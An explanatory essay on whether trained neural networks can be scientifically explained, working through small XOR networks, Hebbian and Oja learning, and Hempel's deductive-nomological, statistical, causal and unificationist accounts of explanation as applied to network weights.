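# Can neural networks be scientifically explained, and how far can symbols explain them?

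## What is there to explain in a network that organised itself?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through many simple units with weighted connections between them. Such networks label photographs, translate text and answer questions in chatbots. Engineers choose how to lay out the units, but a training procedure sets the weights, of which a large language model has billions, by making many small corrections based on data. So when a trained network does something well, or something odd, nobody can explain it by looking up what a designer intended each part to do. Engineers, neuroscientists and philosophers disagree about whether science can explain it in some other way, as it explains a chemical reaction or a heartbeat.

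### Units, weights and activations

A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of the connection that carries it, adds up the products, adds a constant of its own (the bias), and puts the total through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation. Activity in the sending unit pushes the receiving unit's activation up if the weight is positive and down if it is negative. Input units hold the data, output units hold the answer, and the units in between are called hidden units.

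Here is a network small enough to work through on paper. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each of them 0 or 1, and its fixed function is step(z), which is 1 if z is above 0 and otherwise 0. There are two hidden units and one output:

h1 = step(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

h2 = step(x1 + x2 − 1.5)

y = step(h1 − h2 − 0.5)

The weights from the inputs are all 1, the weights into the output are 1 and −1, and the biases are −0.5, −1.5 and −0.5. No training produced these values. They are a human choice, made for clarity. Only four inputs are possible:

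| x1, x2 | x1 + x2 − 0.5 | h1 | x1 + x2 − 1.5 | h2 | h1 − h2 − 0.5 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

So y is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Logicians call this function exclusive or (XOR). The unit h1 is on when at least one input is on, h2 is on when both are, and the output is on when h1 is on and h2 is off.

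The task needs the hidden units. Suppose the output took the inputs directly, as y = step(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b). The input 0, 0 gives 0 only if b is at most 0. Each input on its own gives 1 only if w1 + b and w2 + b are both above 0. Adding those two gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, so w1 + w2 + b is greater than −b, which is at least 0. The input 1, 1 therefore gives 1 instead of 0, whatever the weights.

### How training sets the weights

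Training replaces the human choice of weights with a procedure. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) gave the classic version in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. The weights start as small random numbers. For each input, the network computes an output y, which is compared with the desired output d. The total error is E = ½ Σ (y − d)², summed over all output units and all training cases. The procedure then calculates, for every weight w, how E would change if that weight rose slightly (the partial derivative ∂E/∂w). It moves each weight a little in the opposite direction, by Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε sets the step size, and repeats the process. Back-propagation computes all these derivatives together efficiently by starting from the errors at the output and applying the chain rule backwards, layer by layer. The step function is useless for this because its slope is zero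 everywhere except at the jump. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams instead used a smooth curve, 1/(1 + e^−z), which rises gradually from 0 to 1.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had tried the exactly-one-input problem the year before. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985) shows a network produced by 558 training passes through the four cases. It has a single hidden unit, plus direct connections from the inputs to the output. Each input feeds the hidden unit with a weight of −6.4 and the output unit with a weight of −4.2. The hidden unit feeds the output with a weight of −9.4. The biases are 2.2 for the hidden unit and 6.3 for the output. For the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, the output is about 0.10, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.11. These values are close to 0.1 and 0.9, which the researchers typically set as targets because the smooth curve never reaches 0 or 1.

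This solution differs from the hand-made one above. The hidden unit comes on only when both inputs are off, and it then turns the output off. When both inputs are on, their direct connections to the output turn it off. But training can also produce a solution like the hand-made one, which is the smallest case of a counting scheme that Rumelhart and colleagues describe for telling whether the number of active inputs is odd or even. In that scheme, one hidden unit comes on when at least one input is on, the next when at least two are, and so on, and the weights from these units to the output alternate in sign. Their trained network with four inputs settled on the same scheme, except that it counted the inputs that were off instead of those that were on.

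### Two senses of "self-organising"

The 1986 paper introduces its procedure as an attempt to design "self-organizing neural networks". This may surprise a reader who has just seen that the procedure must be given the correct answers, but the term has two meanings.

In the narrow sense, a self-organising network learns without correct answers. The standard example is in Kohonen's *Self-Organized Formation of Topologically Correct Feature Maps* (1982). It uses a grid of units that start with random weights. At each step, all the units receive the same new input. The unit with the largest weighted sum and its eight neighbours on the grid turn their weights slightly towards that input, and the other units stay as they are. Kohonen writes that "no decision process or supervision is involved". After many steps, units near one another respond to similar inputs, so the grid has become a map of the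 data.

In another of Kohonen's simulations, ten units in a row received signals from resonators with randomly chosen frequencies. After 2,000 steps of one run, the units were in order of the frequency each responded to most, rising from 0.55 at one end to 0.98 near the other, except that the last unit was out of place. In another run, of 3,500 steps, the frequencies fell along the row from 0.99 to 0.59.

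In the broad sense, a network is self-organising if its internal structure arises from a learning rule and data, whether or not the data include correct answers. Almost every network in use today qualifies. Language models fall between the two senses because they train by predicting the next piece of a text, so there is a correct answer, but it comes from the text and nobody has to label it.

In both senses, a self-organised network still depends on what people put into it. Kohonen fixed the grid and decided which units count as neighbours. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list what goes into any such system: an architecture, a dataset, an objective and a learning rule with its starting values. People specify or collect all of these, but nobody writes the final arrangement of weights. This is why the broad sense is the one that raises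 the problem of explanation, and the problem is as great for a network trained on a million correct labels as for one trained on none.

### Why reading every number is not enough

For anyone with access to a network's weights, "nothing about the learning process is hidden", as Simon and colleagues put it. Researchers can record every weight, activation and error at every step, which is more than a biologist can do with a living brain. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of explaining networks to complexity. The parts are simple, but enormous numbers of them interact in nonlinear ways, and there is still no unified scientific framework for why or how trained networks do what they do.

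In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code, which students understand, can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Once the network is trained, anyone can compute any aspect of its internal activity, so in that sense a complete description exists. Yet Lillicrap and Kording report that neither they nor anyone they know feels that they grasp how the processing works.

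Not feeling that we understand a network is weak evidence that an explanation is missing. Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, warns against confusing the feeling of understanding with actual understanding, since people can be satisfied by a false explanation or unsatisfied by a true one. An inability to do something is stronger evidence, and Lillicrap and Kording propose a test of this kind. If people had a useful language for describing trained networks, a programmer could write a strong image recogniser or Go player directly, without training. XOR passes this test, as the hand-made network shows. Lillicrap and Kording knew of no such language for image recognition or Go in 2019, and they concluded that people understand the rules of learning far better than they understand what learning produces.

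The weights of the trained XOR network don't explain how it works on their own. A reader finds out that −9.4 acts as a veto by running the four cases and noticing when the hidden unit is on. Rumelhart and colleagues did a harder analysis of this kind on a network that detects whether a row of six binary inputs is symmetrical about its middle. Training took 1,425 passes through the 64 possible inputs and left two hidden units with weights of about 3.6, 7.1 and 14.2 on each side of the midpoint, equal in size and opposite in sign. The researchers still had to work out how these weights detect symmetry. They saw that the sizes are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so each of the eight patterns on one half of the row sends a different total to the hidden unit, and only the mirror-image pattern on the other half can cancel it. When the two halves cancel, the hidden units stay off and the output comes on.

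With two hidden units, a person can do this by inspecting the network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that single neurons and parameters in large networks often don't match any meaningful role cleanly, so researchers look for patterns spread over many units. How far they can get is an open question. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) says there is no guarantee of a satisfying description for every trained network, but it is reasonable to hope for one that is more compact than the full list of weights and activity values.

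### Four things one may want explained

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and what explains it the explanans. If a window shatters because a rock hit it, the shattering is the explanandum and the rock's impact is the explanans. Räz (2024) gives this example in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* and uses the distinction to sort out what people mean when they ask for interpretable networks. Thompson adds that an explanation is always of a phenomenon, never of an object or a system. On that view, "explain this network" is an incomplete request, and people complete it in at least four ways.

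Someone may want to know about a single output, such as why the hand-made network gives 0 for the input 1, 1. Räz shows that even this can be several questions. A person who receives an unwelcome prediction may want to know why she got 0 where another input would have got 1, which small change to her own data would flip the result, or why anyone used this model on her when a different one might have given a different result. An account of how the model works does not answer the last question. For a language model, the explanation needed also depends on what counts as the output. The network returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), but the reader sees only a token picked from that distribution. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider the network in isolation, so the question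 is why it returns the distribution it does.

A general capacity is a different thing to explain. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, which together yield 104 facts of the form "this person has that relative". After training on 100 of the facts, the network got the other four right. A record of past outputs cannot explain that. Their explanation was that the hidden units receiving the person's name had come to encode useful properties. One unit mostly separated English from Italian, another tracked the generation, and another the branch of the family. Since most of these units ignored nationality, an English person and the Italian counterpart had nearly the same code, and what the network had learned about one carried over to the other. Four facts are a very small test, and some of the units' legibility came from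 a gradual shrinking of the weights that the researchers had added during training to make them easier to interpret. Still, their account has the right form for an explanation of a capacity. Williams and colleagues note that a task usually has many possible algorithms, so knowing that a network has a capacity does not settle how it works. The two XOR networks above, for example, use different algorithms for the same task.

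There is also the question of why training reached this solution and not another. In the hand-made network, the weights are what they are because somebody picked them. In the trained network, we need to explain why the hidden unit became a detector for "neither input" when a detector for "both inputs" would have served equally well. We also need to explain why one of Kohonen's two rows of units ended up ascending and the other descending. Failures need explaining too. In hundreds of XOR runs, Rumelhart and colleagues saw training get stuck twice, both times in the same state, with the network giving 0.5 for two of the four inputs. To explain that, we have to describe how the error changes as the weights move, and even a perfect account of what each hidden unit does in the finished network would not help much.

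The last things to explain are regularities that many networks share. Yves Chauvin, a student in the same laboratory, trained XOR networks with different numbers of hidden units and found that the average number of presentations they needed fell from about 245 with two hidden units to about 120 with 32. The average followed the formula 280 − 33 log₂ H, where H is the number of hidden units, up to about 40 units. Analysing the parts of one of these networks would not explain the formula. The best-known modern regularity is that large networks predict well on new data, although many have so many adjustable weights relative to their training data that one would expect them to memorise the examples and fail on anything else. In 2024 Räz found several promising proposals but no satisfactory answer, and he expected the eventual explanation to be statistical.

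People often talk past one another because they mix up these questions. Someone who says that nobody understands neural networks may have the last question in mind, while someone who replies by explaining what a set of hidden units does has answered the question about a capacity.

### Explaining a network and explaining with one

In all four cases, the network is the thing under study. Scientists also use networks to explain other things, and then the network is part of the explanation. Räz distinguishes the two as understanding of a model and understanding with a model.

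The brain is the most contested case. Thompson describes researchers who want to know what the auditory system extracts from sound. In the older method, researchers built several small models by hand, each based on a different hypothesis (the neurons respond to timing, to pitch, or to both jointly), and checked which best predicted the recorded neural activity. In the newer method, they train a network to classify natural sounds and use its internal activity to make the prediction. The network often predicts better, but its features came from training, so nobody knows in advance what they stand for. Critics say the researchers now have two black boxes, the auditory system and the network, instead of one.

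The critics are right that predicting neural activity well does not by itself show which features the brain uses. How much this matters depends on the researchers' goal. The network is already a success if they want to forecast neural activity, but if they want to know what the auditory system computes, they need some explanation of the network before they can use it to explain the brain. The 2022 paper on neuroscience tools instead treats trained networks as a test of neuroscience's methods. If a method cannot make sense of a network in which everything is measurable, there is little reason to trust it on a brain.

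### What would count as an answer

Philosophers do not agree on what an explanation is. On the positivist account, which Carl Hempel put into its standard form in 1948, we explain an event by deriving a statement of it from laws and particular facts. The output of the hand-made network follows from its equations and its input, but it is an open question whether those equations count as laws. On the mechanistic account, we explain a phenomenon by showing how organised parts and their activities produce it, so an explanation of XOR would describe what h1 and h2 do and how the output combines them. Some sceptics about explanation deny that science aims at anything beyond description and prediction. Others accept that it does, but deny that networks can have explanations that go beyond these.

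All of these also raise the question of what language the answer should be in. A symbolic account uses discrete symbols with stated meanings, combined by explicit rules, to describe what a network does. One rule is enough for the hand-made network: y is on if x1 or x2 is on, but not both. This rule is exact for all four inputs. The trained network's outputs are 0.10, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.11, so they match the rule only after rounding.

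## Does deriving an output from the weights explain it?

Anyone who has a network's weights can calculate its output for any input. If explaining an event means deriving it from laws and particular facts, as positivists hold, then a trained network should be easy to explain. Yet a person can have every weight of the trained XOR network and still not know how it does its task. Either a derivation can fall short of an explanation, or we already have explanations of networks and lack something else, and philosophers have defended both answers.

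### Explanation as an argument

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) begins with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly, then rises fast. It drops because the glass warms and expands first, which leaves more room inside the tube. It rises when the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass. Some statements in this explanation describe the particular case, in which a glass tube partly filled with mercury is put in hot water. The others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how glass conducts heat. Together, these statements entail that the mercury will drop and then rise.

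Hempel and Oppenheim generalise this into a form of argument:

C1, C2, …, Ck (particular facts)

L1, L2, …, Lr (general laws)

Therefore E (the event)

Philosophers call an argument of this form a deductive-nomological (DN) explanation, from the Greek *nomos*, law. It must meet four conditions. E must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include general laws, and the derivation must require them. The premises must be testable, at least in principle, by observation or experiment. The premises must also be true. Strong evidence for them is not enough, because if later findings refute a premise, Hempel and Oppenheim want to be able to say that the argument never was an explanation.

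They also claim that explanation and prediction have the same structure. We call an argument an explanation if we find its premises after E has happened, and a prediction if we derive E from them beforehand. So an explanation is fully adequate only if someone who had its premises in time could have predicted the event. "The car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed" is not fully adequate, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout and the speed alone.

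According to Hempel, deriving an event from laws helps us understand it because the derivation shows that the event "was to be expected" given the circumstances and the laws (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*).

Many laws give only probabilities, and Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, distinguished inductive explanation from deductive explanation. Suppose that most people with a streptococcus infection recover if they take penicillin, and that John Jones had such an infection, took penicillin and recovered. His recovery doesn't follow logically from these facts, but they make it highly probable, which is enough for what Hempel called an inductive-statistical (IS) explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the probability must be high. If fewer than half of such patients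 recovered, the penicillin would not explain Jones's recovery.

### The small network's output as a derivation

The hand-made XOR network gives 1 for the input (1, 0). In Hempel and Oppenheim's form, the explanation looks like this:

Facts: x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

The laws are that, for every input, h1 = step(x1 + x2 − 0.5), h2 = step(x1 + x2 − 1.5) and y = step(h1 − h2 − 0.5).

First, 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so h1 = 1. Next, 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5, so h2 = 0. Finally, 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

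Therefore y = 1.

The argument is logically valid, but whether it meets the other conditions depends on what we mean by "the network". If we mean a program running on a computer, the equations are claims about a machine, and a fault in the machine could make them false. If we mean a mathematical object, the equations define it, so the conclusion is arithmetic that no observation could refute. The argument could therefore explain an event only if it is about the running program. In that case, the same argument could also have served as a prediction, since anyone with the equations could have worked out the output in advance.

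The same method works for the trained XOR network. For the input (1, 0), its hidden unit receives −6.4 + 2.2 = −4.2, which the smooth curve turns into an activation of about 0.015. The output unit receives 6.3 − 4.2 − 9.4 × 0.015, or about 1.96, which the curve turns into 0.88. But neither derivation shows what the two networks have in common, which is that both respond when exactly one input is on.

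Both derivations also fail to show which of their premises mattered. In the hand-made network, x2 is 0, so the weights on its connections could have had any value without changing the output. The weight from x1 to h1 could have been any number above 0.5. The derivation includes the exact values of all these weights, and a reader has to do extra work to find out that most of this precision doesn't affect the output.

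A much shorter argument also seems to fit the form: "Whenever the input is (1, 0), the output is 1. The input is (1, 0). Therefore the output is 1." Four such general statements would cover everything the network does with inputs of 0 and 1. They are true and testable, but they don't explain why the network behaves as it does. Hempel and Oppenheim met a similar difficulty with explanations of laws. Kepler's laws of planetary motion combined with Boyle's law of gases entail Kepler's laws, but this doesn't explain them, because it only repeats them. Deriving Kepler's laws from Newton's is a real explanation, because Newton's laws are more comprehensive. Hempel and Oppenheim could not find a precise criterion for this difference and left it as an open problem. The XOR network's equations do have some of this broader scope, since they also determine what the output would be if an input were 0.7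 or if somebody cut a connection.

### The argument that complexity never defeats an explanation

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, accept derivations from the weights as explanations, however long they are. They are responding to a common worry that more accurate AI systems in medicine are harder to explain, which they think confuses explaining with understanding. They argue that networks are explainable on four standard accounts of explanation: Hempel's DN and IS models and two causal accounts, the mechanistic one and Wesley Salmon's, which traces causal processes and their interactions.

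Erasmus and colleagues' main claim, which they call the indefeasibility thesis, is that a phenomenon stays just as explainable however complicated its explanation becomes. Suppose a DN explanation derives x from a law L and some facts. If we replace L with a hundred more detailed laws that jointly entail it, the premises are harder to survey, but x still follows from laws and facts. For example, we can explain why a steel ball rolls towards a magnet by citing the law that magnets attract ferrous metals, or by citing friction, distance and the forces on each part of the ball. The longer version is less appealing but just as much an explanation. They argue in the same way that a complicated mechanism is still a mechanism.

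They apply this to a network that classifies mammograms (breast X-rays) by tissue density, because dense tissue is a risk factor for breast cancer. Researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built the network on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with 18 layers. The first 17 are convolutional, meaning each applies the same small sets of weights at every position in the image. The last layer combines the results into a score for each category. The researchers had 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women and trained the network on 41,479 of the images. On 8,977 test images, it agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time across four categories (fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense) and 87% of the time when choosing only between dense and non-dense. When the hospital put it to use, agreement was 90% and 94%, respectively.

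To explain why the network put an image in a particular category, Erasmus and colleagues list the numbers that encode the image, the architecture and all the weights, and derive the output from them. They treat two premises as law-like, one describing how the weights produced the output value and the other stating that the network assigns an image to the most probable class. Both are odd candidates for laws. Engineers chose the assignment rule and could have chosen another, such as reporting dense tissue whenever its score passes 30%. The premise about the weights concerns only one network. Erasmus and colleagues also include the output value itself among the particular facts. That premise must be removed, since Hempel and Oppenheim do not let a conclusion follow from the particular facts alone, but the argument doesn't need it because the weights and the image already determine the output.

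To explain why the network is usually right, they use the IS model. Details of the training process serve as statistical laws, the nature of the mammograms supplies the facts, and together these are supposed to make accurate outputs probable. This is only a sketch, and it lacks the important part, a law that gives the probability of accuracy for networks trained this way on similar data. The training can't be the whole explanation, since the same classifier agreed with the experts 77% of the time in one setting and 90% in another.

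The indefeasibility thesis is weaker for statistical explanations than for deductive ones. Suppose doctors learn that Jones had a strain of streptococcus that penicillin rarely cures. Adding this fact to the premises makes his recovery improbable, so by Hempel's standard the penicillin no longer explains it. Erasmus and colleagues hold that the explanation has become less successful but is still an explanation. However, their summary of the IS model excludes explanations that give the outcome too low a probability, which is inconsistent with this view.

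This hardly affects the breast classifier, whose weights and input fix its output, but it does affect a chatbot that picks each token at random from a distribution. If the chatbot picks a token with a probability of 0.03, the distribution gives no IS explanation of that choice. We could restore a DN explanation by adding the random-number generator's output, but few people who ask why a chatbot used a certain word want to know those numbers.

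### Explanation, understanding and interpretation

Erasmus and colleagues think that people keep asking for explanations of networks, even if we already have them, because they want understanding. To understand something, a person must have an explanation of it and also meet a further condition that depends on the person. Philosophers disagree about that condition. Some say the person must grasp the explanation. Henk de Regt requires an intelligible theory, one whose characteristic consequences a scientist can recognise without doing exact calculations. On any of these views, an engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist does not, and an explanation can be too complex for either of them to understand. So a person can explain something without understanding it.

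Erasmus and colleagues use "interpretation" to mean turning an explanation into a more understandable one. One way is to explain fewer cases. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of a number, so that −3 and 3 both give 3. Someone who only cares about positive inputs can replace this function with a simpler one, "the output equals the input". Another way is to approximate the network with a simpler model, such as a decision tree (a branching series of questions). Erasmus and colleagues admit that this often fails to help, because a tree that closely matches a useful network tends to be very large.

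Replacing the XOR network's equations with the rule "the output is on when exactly one input is on" is an interpretation in this sense. It passes de Regt's test because anyone who knows the rule can tell the output for each pair of inputs without adding up weights.

Some philosophers object that an explanation has to suit its audience, so a list of weights that helps nobody understand the output doesn't explain it. Erasmus and colleagues reply that it is normal, when learning, to have an explanation before understanding it. This seems right, since a student may follow every line of a proof long before seeing why it works.

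But the distinction doesn't account for everything that is missing. The rule about exactly one input is easier to hold in mind than the derivation for (1, 0), but it also covers how the output changes from one input to another, which a derivation for a single case does not. Even somebody with a perfect memory and unlimited patience would learn something from the rule that was not in that derivation. They could get it from the equations by working through the other three cases, but they would then have a different explanation, of how the output varies with the input. Whether a long derivation is enough therefore depends partly on which of the questions about a network we are asking, and it works best when the question is about a single output.

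### Is a list of weights a law?

According to the indefeasibility thesis, if we start with an explanation, adding complexity won't destroy it. But on the DN account, we have an explanation to start with only if at least one premise is a law, so whether deriving an output from the weights explains it depends largely on whether the weights count as laws.

A statement can be true and general without being a law. Hempel and Oppenheim give the example "Every apple in basket b at time t is red". Nobody would explain why a particular apple is red by saying it came from basket b. They conclude that a fundamental law must not refer to particular objects. A law that does, such as the law of free fall on the moon, can still count as a derivative law because it follows from more fundamental ones. For the same reason, they accept "All the sixteen ice cubes in this tray are below 10 degrees" as a derivative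 law but reject the statement about the apples.

An equation for h1 in one particular network is not a fundamental law in this sense. Being derivable from a general learning rule and particular facts is not enough to make it a derivative law either, because accidents can be derived in the same way. Somebody with the same data, starting weights and code could repeat the training and get the same weights, so in a sense the weights follow from the learning rule and those facts. Similarly, with enough botany and a full history of the basket, we could derive that every apple in it is red.

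A better test is to ask what would have happened if things had been different. A green apple put in the basket would have stayed green. But changing the XOR network's input from (1, 0) to (1, 1) would have changed its output to 0, as the equations imply. So although the weights don't look like laws of nature, they aren't accidental in the way the basket's contents are.

Woodward (2000) argues that most explanatory generalisations in fields such as biology, psychology and economics have this in-between status, being neither laws nor pure accidents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Mendel's law of segregation as a disputed case. Under this law, each of an organism's two versions of a gene has a probability of one half of ending up in a given sperm or egg cell. Biologists rely on the law all the time, although it has exceptions.

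Hitchcock and Woodward consider an equation that relates a plant's height to the amounts of water and fertiliser it receives. If changing the two amounts by ΔX1 and ΔX2 would change the height by about a1ΔX1 + a2ΔX2, the equation is explanatory, because it gives us information about how the height depends on each. It doesn't have to be a law. A unit in a neural network also computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and the same reasoning applies to it. This is no longer Hempel's account, because the explanation comes from the information about what depends on what. A derivation is useful because we can extract that information from it.

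A defender of Hempel could move the weights out of the laws and into the particular facts. The law would then be the general rule that every unit applies a fixed function to its weighted inputs plus its bias, which mentions no particular network. But this rule is the definition of a unit, and Hempel and Oppenheim want the laws in an explanation, taken together, to have factual content. The factual generalisation that remains is that computers of a certain kind carry out their instructions correctly, which engineers can support with the physics of circuits. This gives a DN explanation of why the network classified a mammogram as dense, but its laws would be the same if the computer were calculating taxes, and everything that concerns breast tissue is in the particular facts.

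### Shadows and hexed salt

A sound derivation can fail to explain its conclusion even when its premises include an undisputed law. In the best-known counterexample, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow on level ground when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. We can derive the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the law that light travels in straight lines, and this derivation explains the length. We can also derive the pole's height from the shadow's length, the sun's angle and the same law. This second argument has the DN form too, but it doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall.

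The same reversal is possible in networks. In the hand-made network, if y = 1 and x1 = 1, then x2 must be 0, because otherwise y would be 0. But x2 is 0 because somebody set it to 0, not because of the output. Similarly, in the trained network, if we know an input, its output, and all the other weights and biases, we can calculate that the weight from the hidden unit must be −9.4. Training adjusted that weight in response to errors in earlier outputs, which were computed with earlier weights, so the finished network's output does not explain how the weight got its value.

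The other classic counterexample concerns irrelevant premises. A magician casts a spell on some salt and puts it in water. All hexed salt dissolves in water, this is hexed salt, and therefore it dissolves. The generalisation is true because all salt dissolves, and the derivation needs it, but the spell is irrelevant. Erasmus and colleagues reply that adding irrelevant premises makes an explanation worse without destroying it. They also consider replacing the law about salt with "all and only hexed salt dissolves", which would destroy the explanation because it is false. The classic example fits neither case, because it has no separate law about ordinary salt and its one generalisation, which includes the irrelevant condition, is true.

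They add that the complexity of accurate networks is not irrelevant in the way that the spell is. This is plausible for a network's performance as a whole, but often wrong for a single output. When a unit's activation is 0, the weights on its outgoing connections make no difference to that output, like the weights from x2 in the XOR network. A derivation that lists every weight therefore mixes premises the output depends on with premises it doesn't, and the DN form gives us no way to tell them apart.

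Erasmus and colleagues know that many philosophers trace both problems to Hempel's neglect of causes, and that an account based on interventions might help. They leave Woodward's version aside because it also covers how deep or satisfying an explanation is, which they think has no bearing on whether it is an explanation at all. But the reversed flagpole argument doesn't explain the pole's height even shallowly. To explain a network, we therefore need to know what would change if we changed a particular weight or activation, which researchers can find out by experiment.

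### Does the classifier unify anything?

In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Prasetya (2022) grants that the indefeasibility thesis holds on all four accounts of explanation that Erasmus and colleagues consider, although the penicillin case shows that it doesn't hold on all of them. He argues that it fails on a fifth, the unificationist account that Philip Kitcher developed in the 1980s. For Kitcher, science explains by deriving many phenomena from the same few patterns of argument, so that we have to accept fewer kinds of facts without explanation.

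A pattern here is an argument with blanks in it. Such an argument might include the sentence "Organisms with two copies of A develop P", where the letters mark the blanks. Filling instructions specify what may replace the letters. For example, A must be a version of a gene. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation supply patterns whose blanks we fill with masses, positions, velocities and forces, and the resulting arguments cover planets, cannonballs and tides.

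Kitcher uses three criteria to judge how well a set of argument patterns unifies. The set should yield conclusions about a wide range of phenomena. It should contain few patterns and use few kinds of premises. And the patterns should be stringent, meaning that they tightly restrict what can fill their blanks, so that the arguments resemble one another in more than a trivial way. Without this last criterion, "if P then Q; P; therefore Q" would unify all of science. On this account, complexity does count against an explanation, because more kinds of premises mean less unification.

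Prasetya applies the criteria to the breast classifier. He finds it stringent, since only numbers that correspond to pixels of the image can fill the blanks for the input. But its conclusions are narrow, because it only classifies images of breast tissue. It also needs far too many premises if we follow Erasmus and colleagues and treat the information about every weight as a premise, since the network has 17 convolutional layers. He concludes that the classifier is not explainable in the unificationist sense unless somebody can derive the weights from a smaller set of principles, and he thinks this holds for AI systems in general.

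Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, concede that a long description of one network may add many premises and few conclusions, but they deny that this stops the derivation from being an explanation. They point out that Kitcher's derivations are themselves DN arguments, and that an argument from a less unifying set still belongs to a set that unifies to some extent. They also think that unification is a standard for theories, not single explanations, so the question should be whether the theory of neural networks unifies. They write that there may be no Newton or Darwin of AI yet, but they see some unification. Researchers use gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce error, to analyse many different systems. The ResNet-18 architecture can sort images into over 1,000 categories, not just breast tissue. Researchers can also approximate many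 networks with decision trees.

If less unifying arguments also explain, unificationists lose a good reason to reject the hexed-salt argument, namely that a pattern for hexed salt covers fewer cases than a pattern for all salt. The spell is then part of the explanation again. A strict unificationist will therefore accept only arguments from the set that unifies best, and then Prasetya's objection stands. The reply about theories is stronger, but some of its examples support it better than others. Many engineers use the same architecture, which shows that it is a versatile tool but doesn't yet give us an argument from which we can derive how each resulting network behaves.

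Prasetya's count of premises is also open to question. When we apply Newton's laws to the solar system, we count each planet's mass as a value that fills a blank in the laws, not as a new kind of premise. If we treat the weights the same way, we can derive many conclusions from few premises, because one short pattern covers the breast classifier, both XOR networks and every other network of their general type: take the inputs, multiply by the weights, add the bias, apply the fixed function, and repeat for the next layer.

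But this pattern is not very stringent. Newton's laws rule out countless motions whatever the masses are, while the network pattern rules out almost nothing, because networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like, a result Erasmus and colleagues cite. With the right weights, the pattern would fit a classifier that was always wrong as easily as one that was always right. To make it more stringent, researchers would have to show that training on certain data leads to some weights and not others, which would require laws of learning.

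## Are there laws of how networks learn?

Training applies one short rule repeatedly, so its course may follow laws even if nobody can interpret the weights it produces. The clearest example is a single unit whose final weights we can work out before training begins.

### A unit whose training has a known outcome

Early models of learning in the brain often used a rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, in which a connection gets stronger when the units at both its ends are active. Suppose a unit has inputs x1 and x2 and outputs their weighted sum, y = w1·x1 + w2·x2. Hebb's rule adds γyx1 to the first weight and γyx2 to the second, where γ is a small learning rate. The problem, as course slides from MIT show, is that the weights never stop growing, because the squared length of the weight vector w = (w1, w2) grows at a rate proportional to y².

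Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, rescaled the weights after each step so that their squares always add up to 1. When γ is small, this is almost the same as using a simpler rule:

Δw = γy(x − yw)

The part γyx is Hebb's. The part −γy²w shrinks the weights, and does so more when the output is strong.

To find where the weights end up, Oja averaged the change over the data. Take two inputs that each average zero and whose covariance matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). This means that each input has a variance of 2 and that the two tend to rise and fall together. The average of yx is then (2w1 + w2, w1 + 2w2). If we write V for the average of y², which is 2w1² + 2w1w2 + 2w2², the average changes are:

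Δw1 = γ(2w1 + w2 − V·w1)

Δw2 = γ(w1 + 2w2 − V·w2)

If the weights start at (1, 0) and γ = 0.1, V is 2 and the first step moves them to (1, 0.1). The second moves them to about (0.99, 0.20). Adding the two equations shows that each step changes the sum w1 + w2 by γ(3 − V) times itself, and subtracting them shows that it changes the difference w1 − w2 by γ(1 − V) times itself. Because 3 − V is always larger than 1 − V, the difference shrinks relative to the sum until the two weights are practically equal. The shrinking term keeps their squares adding up to about 1, so each weight ends near 0.71.

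The data vary most along this direction, which statisticians call the first principal component. The output has a variance of 3 there, compared with 2 if the unit passes on just one input and 1 if its weights are (0.71, −0.71). Oja's theorem covers any number of inputs, provided a single direction has the most variance and the starting weights are not exactly at right angles to it. If w1 + w2 is negative at the start, the weights settle at (−0.71, −0.71) instead of (0.71, 0.71). With a fixed γ, the weights keep jittering around their final values. They settle completely only if γ shrinks during training, for example in proportion to 1/t.

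This derivation has the deductive form that Hempel wanted, and it leaves out details that make no difference, since two datasets with the same covariance lead to the same direction however else they differ. We can also work out the result for other data. If the rows were (2, −1) and (−1, 2), the weights would settle on (0.71, −0.71) or its opposite. The theorem even explains how the unit can gain a small capacity. When every input is the same pattern plus random noise of equal strength in all directions, the weights settle on that pattern, and the unit becomes a detector for it.

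### A map with no single landscape

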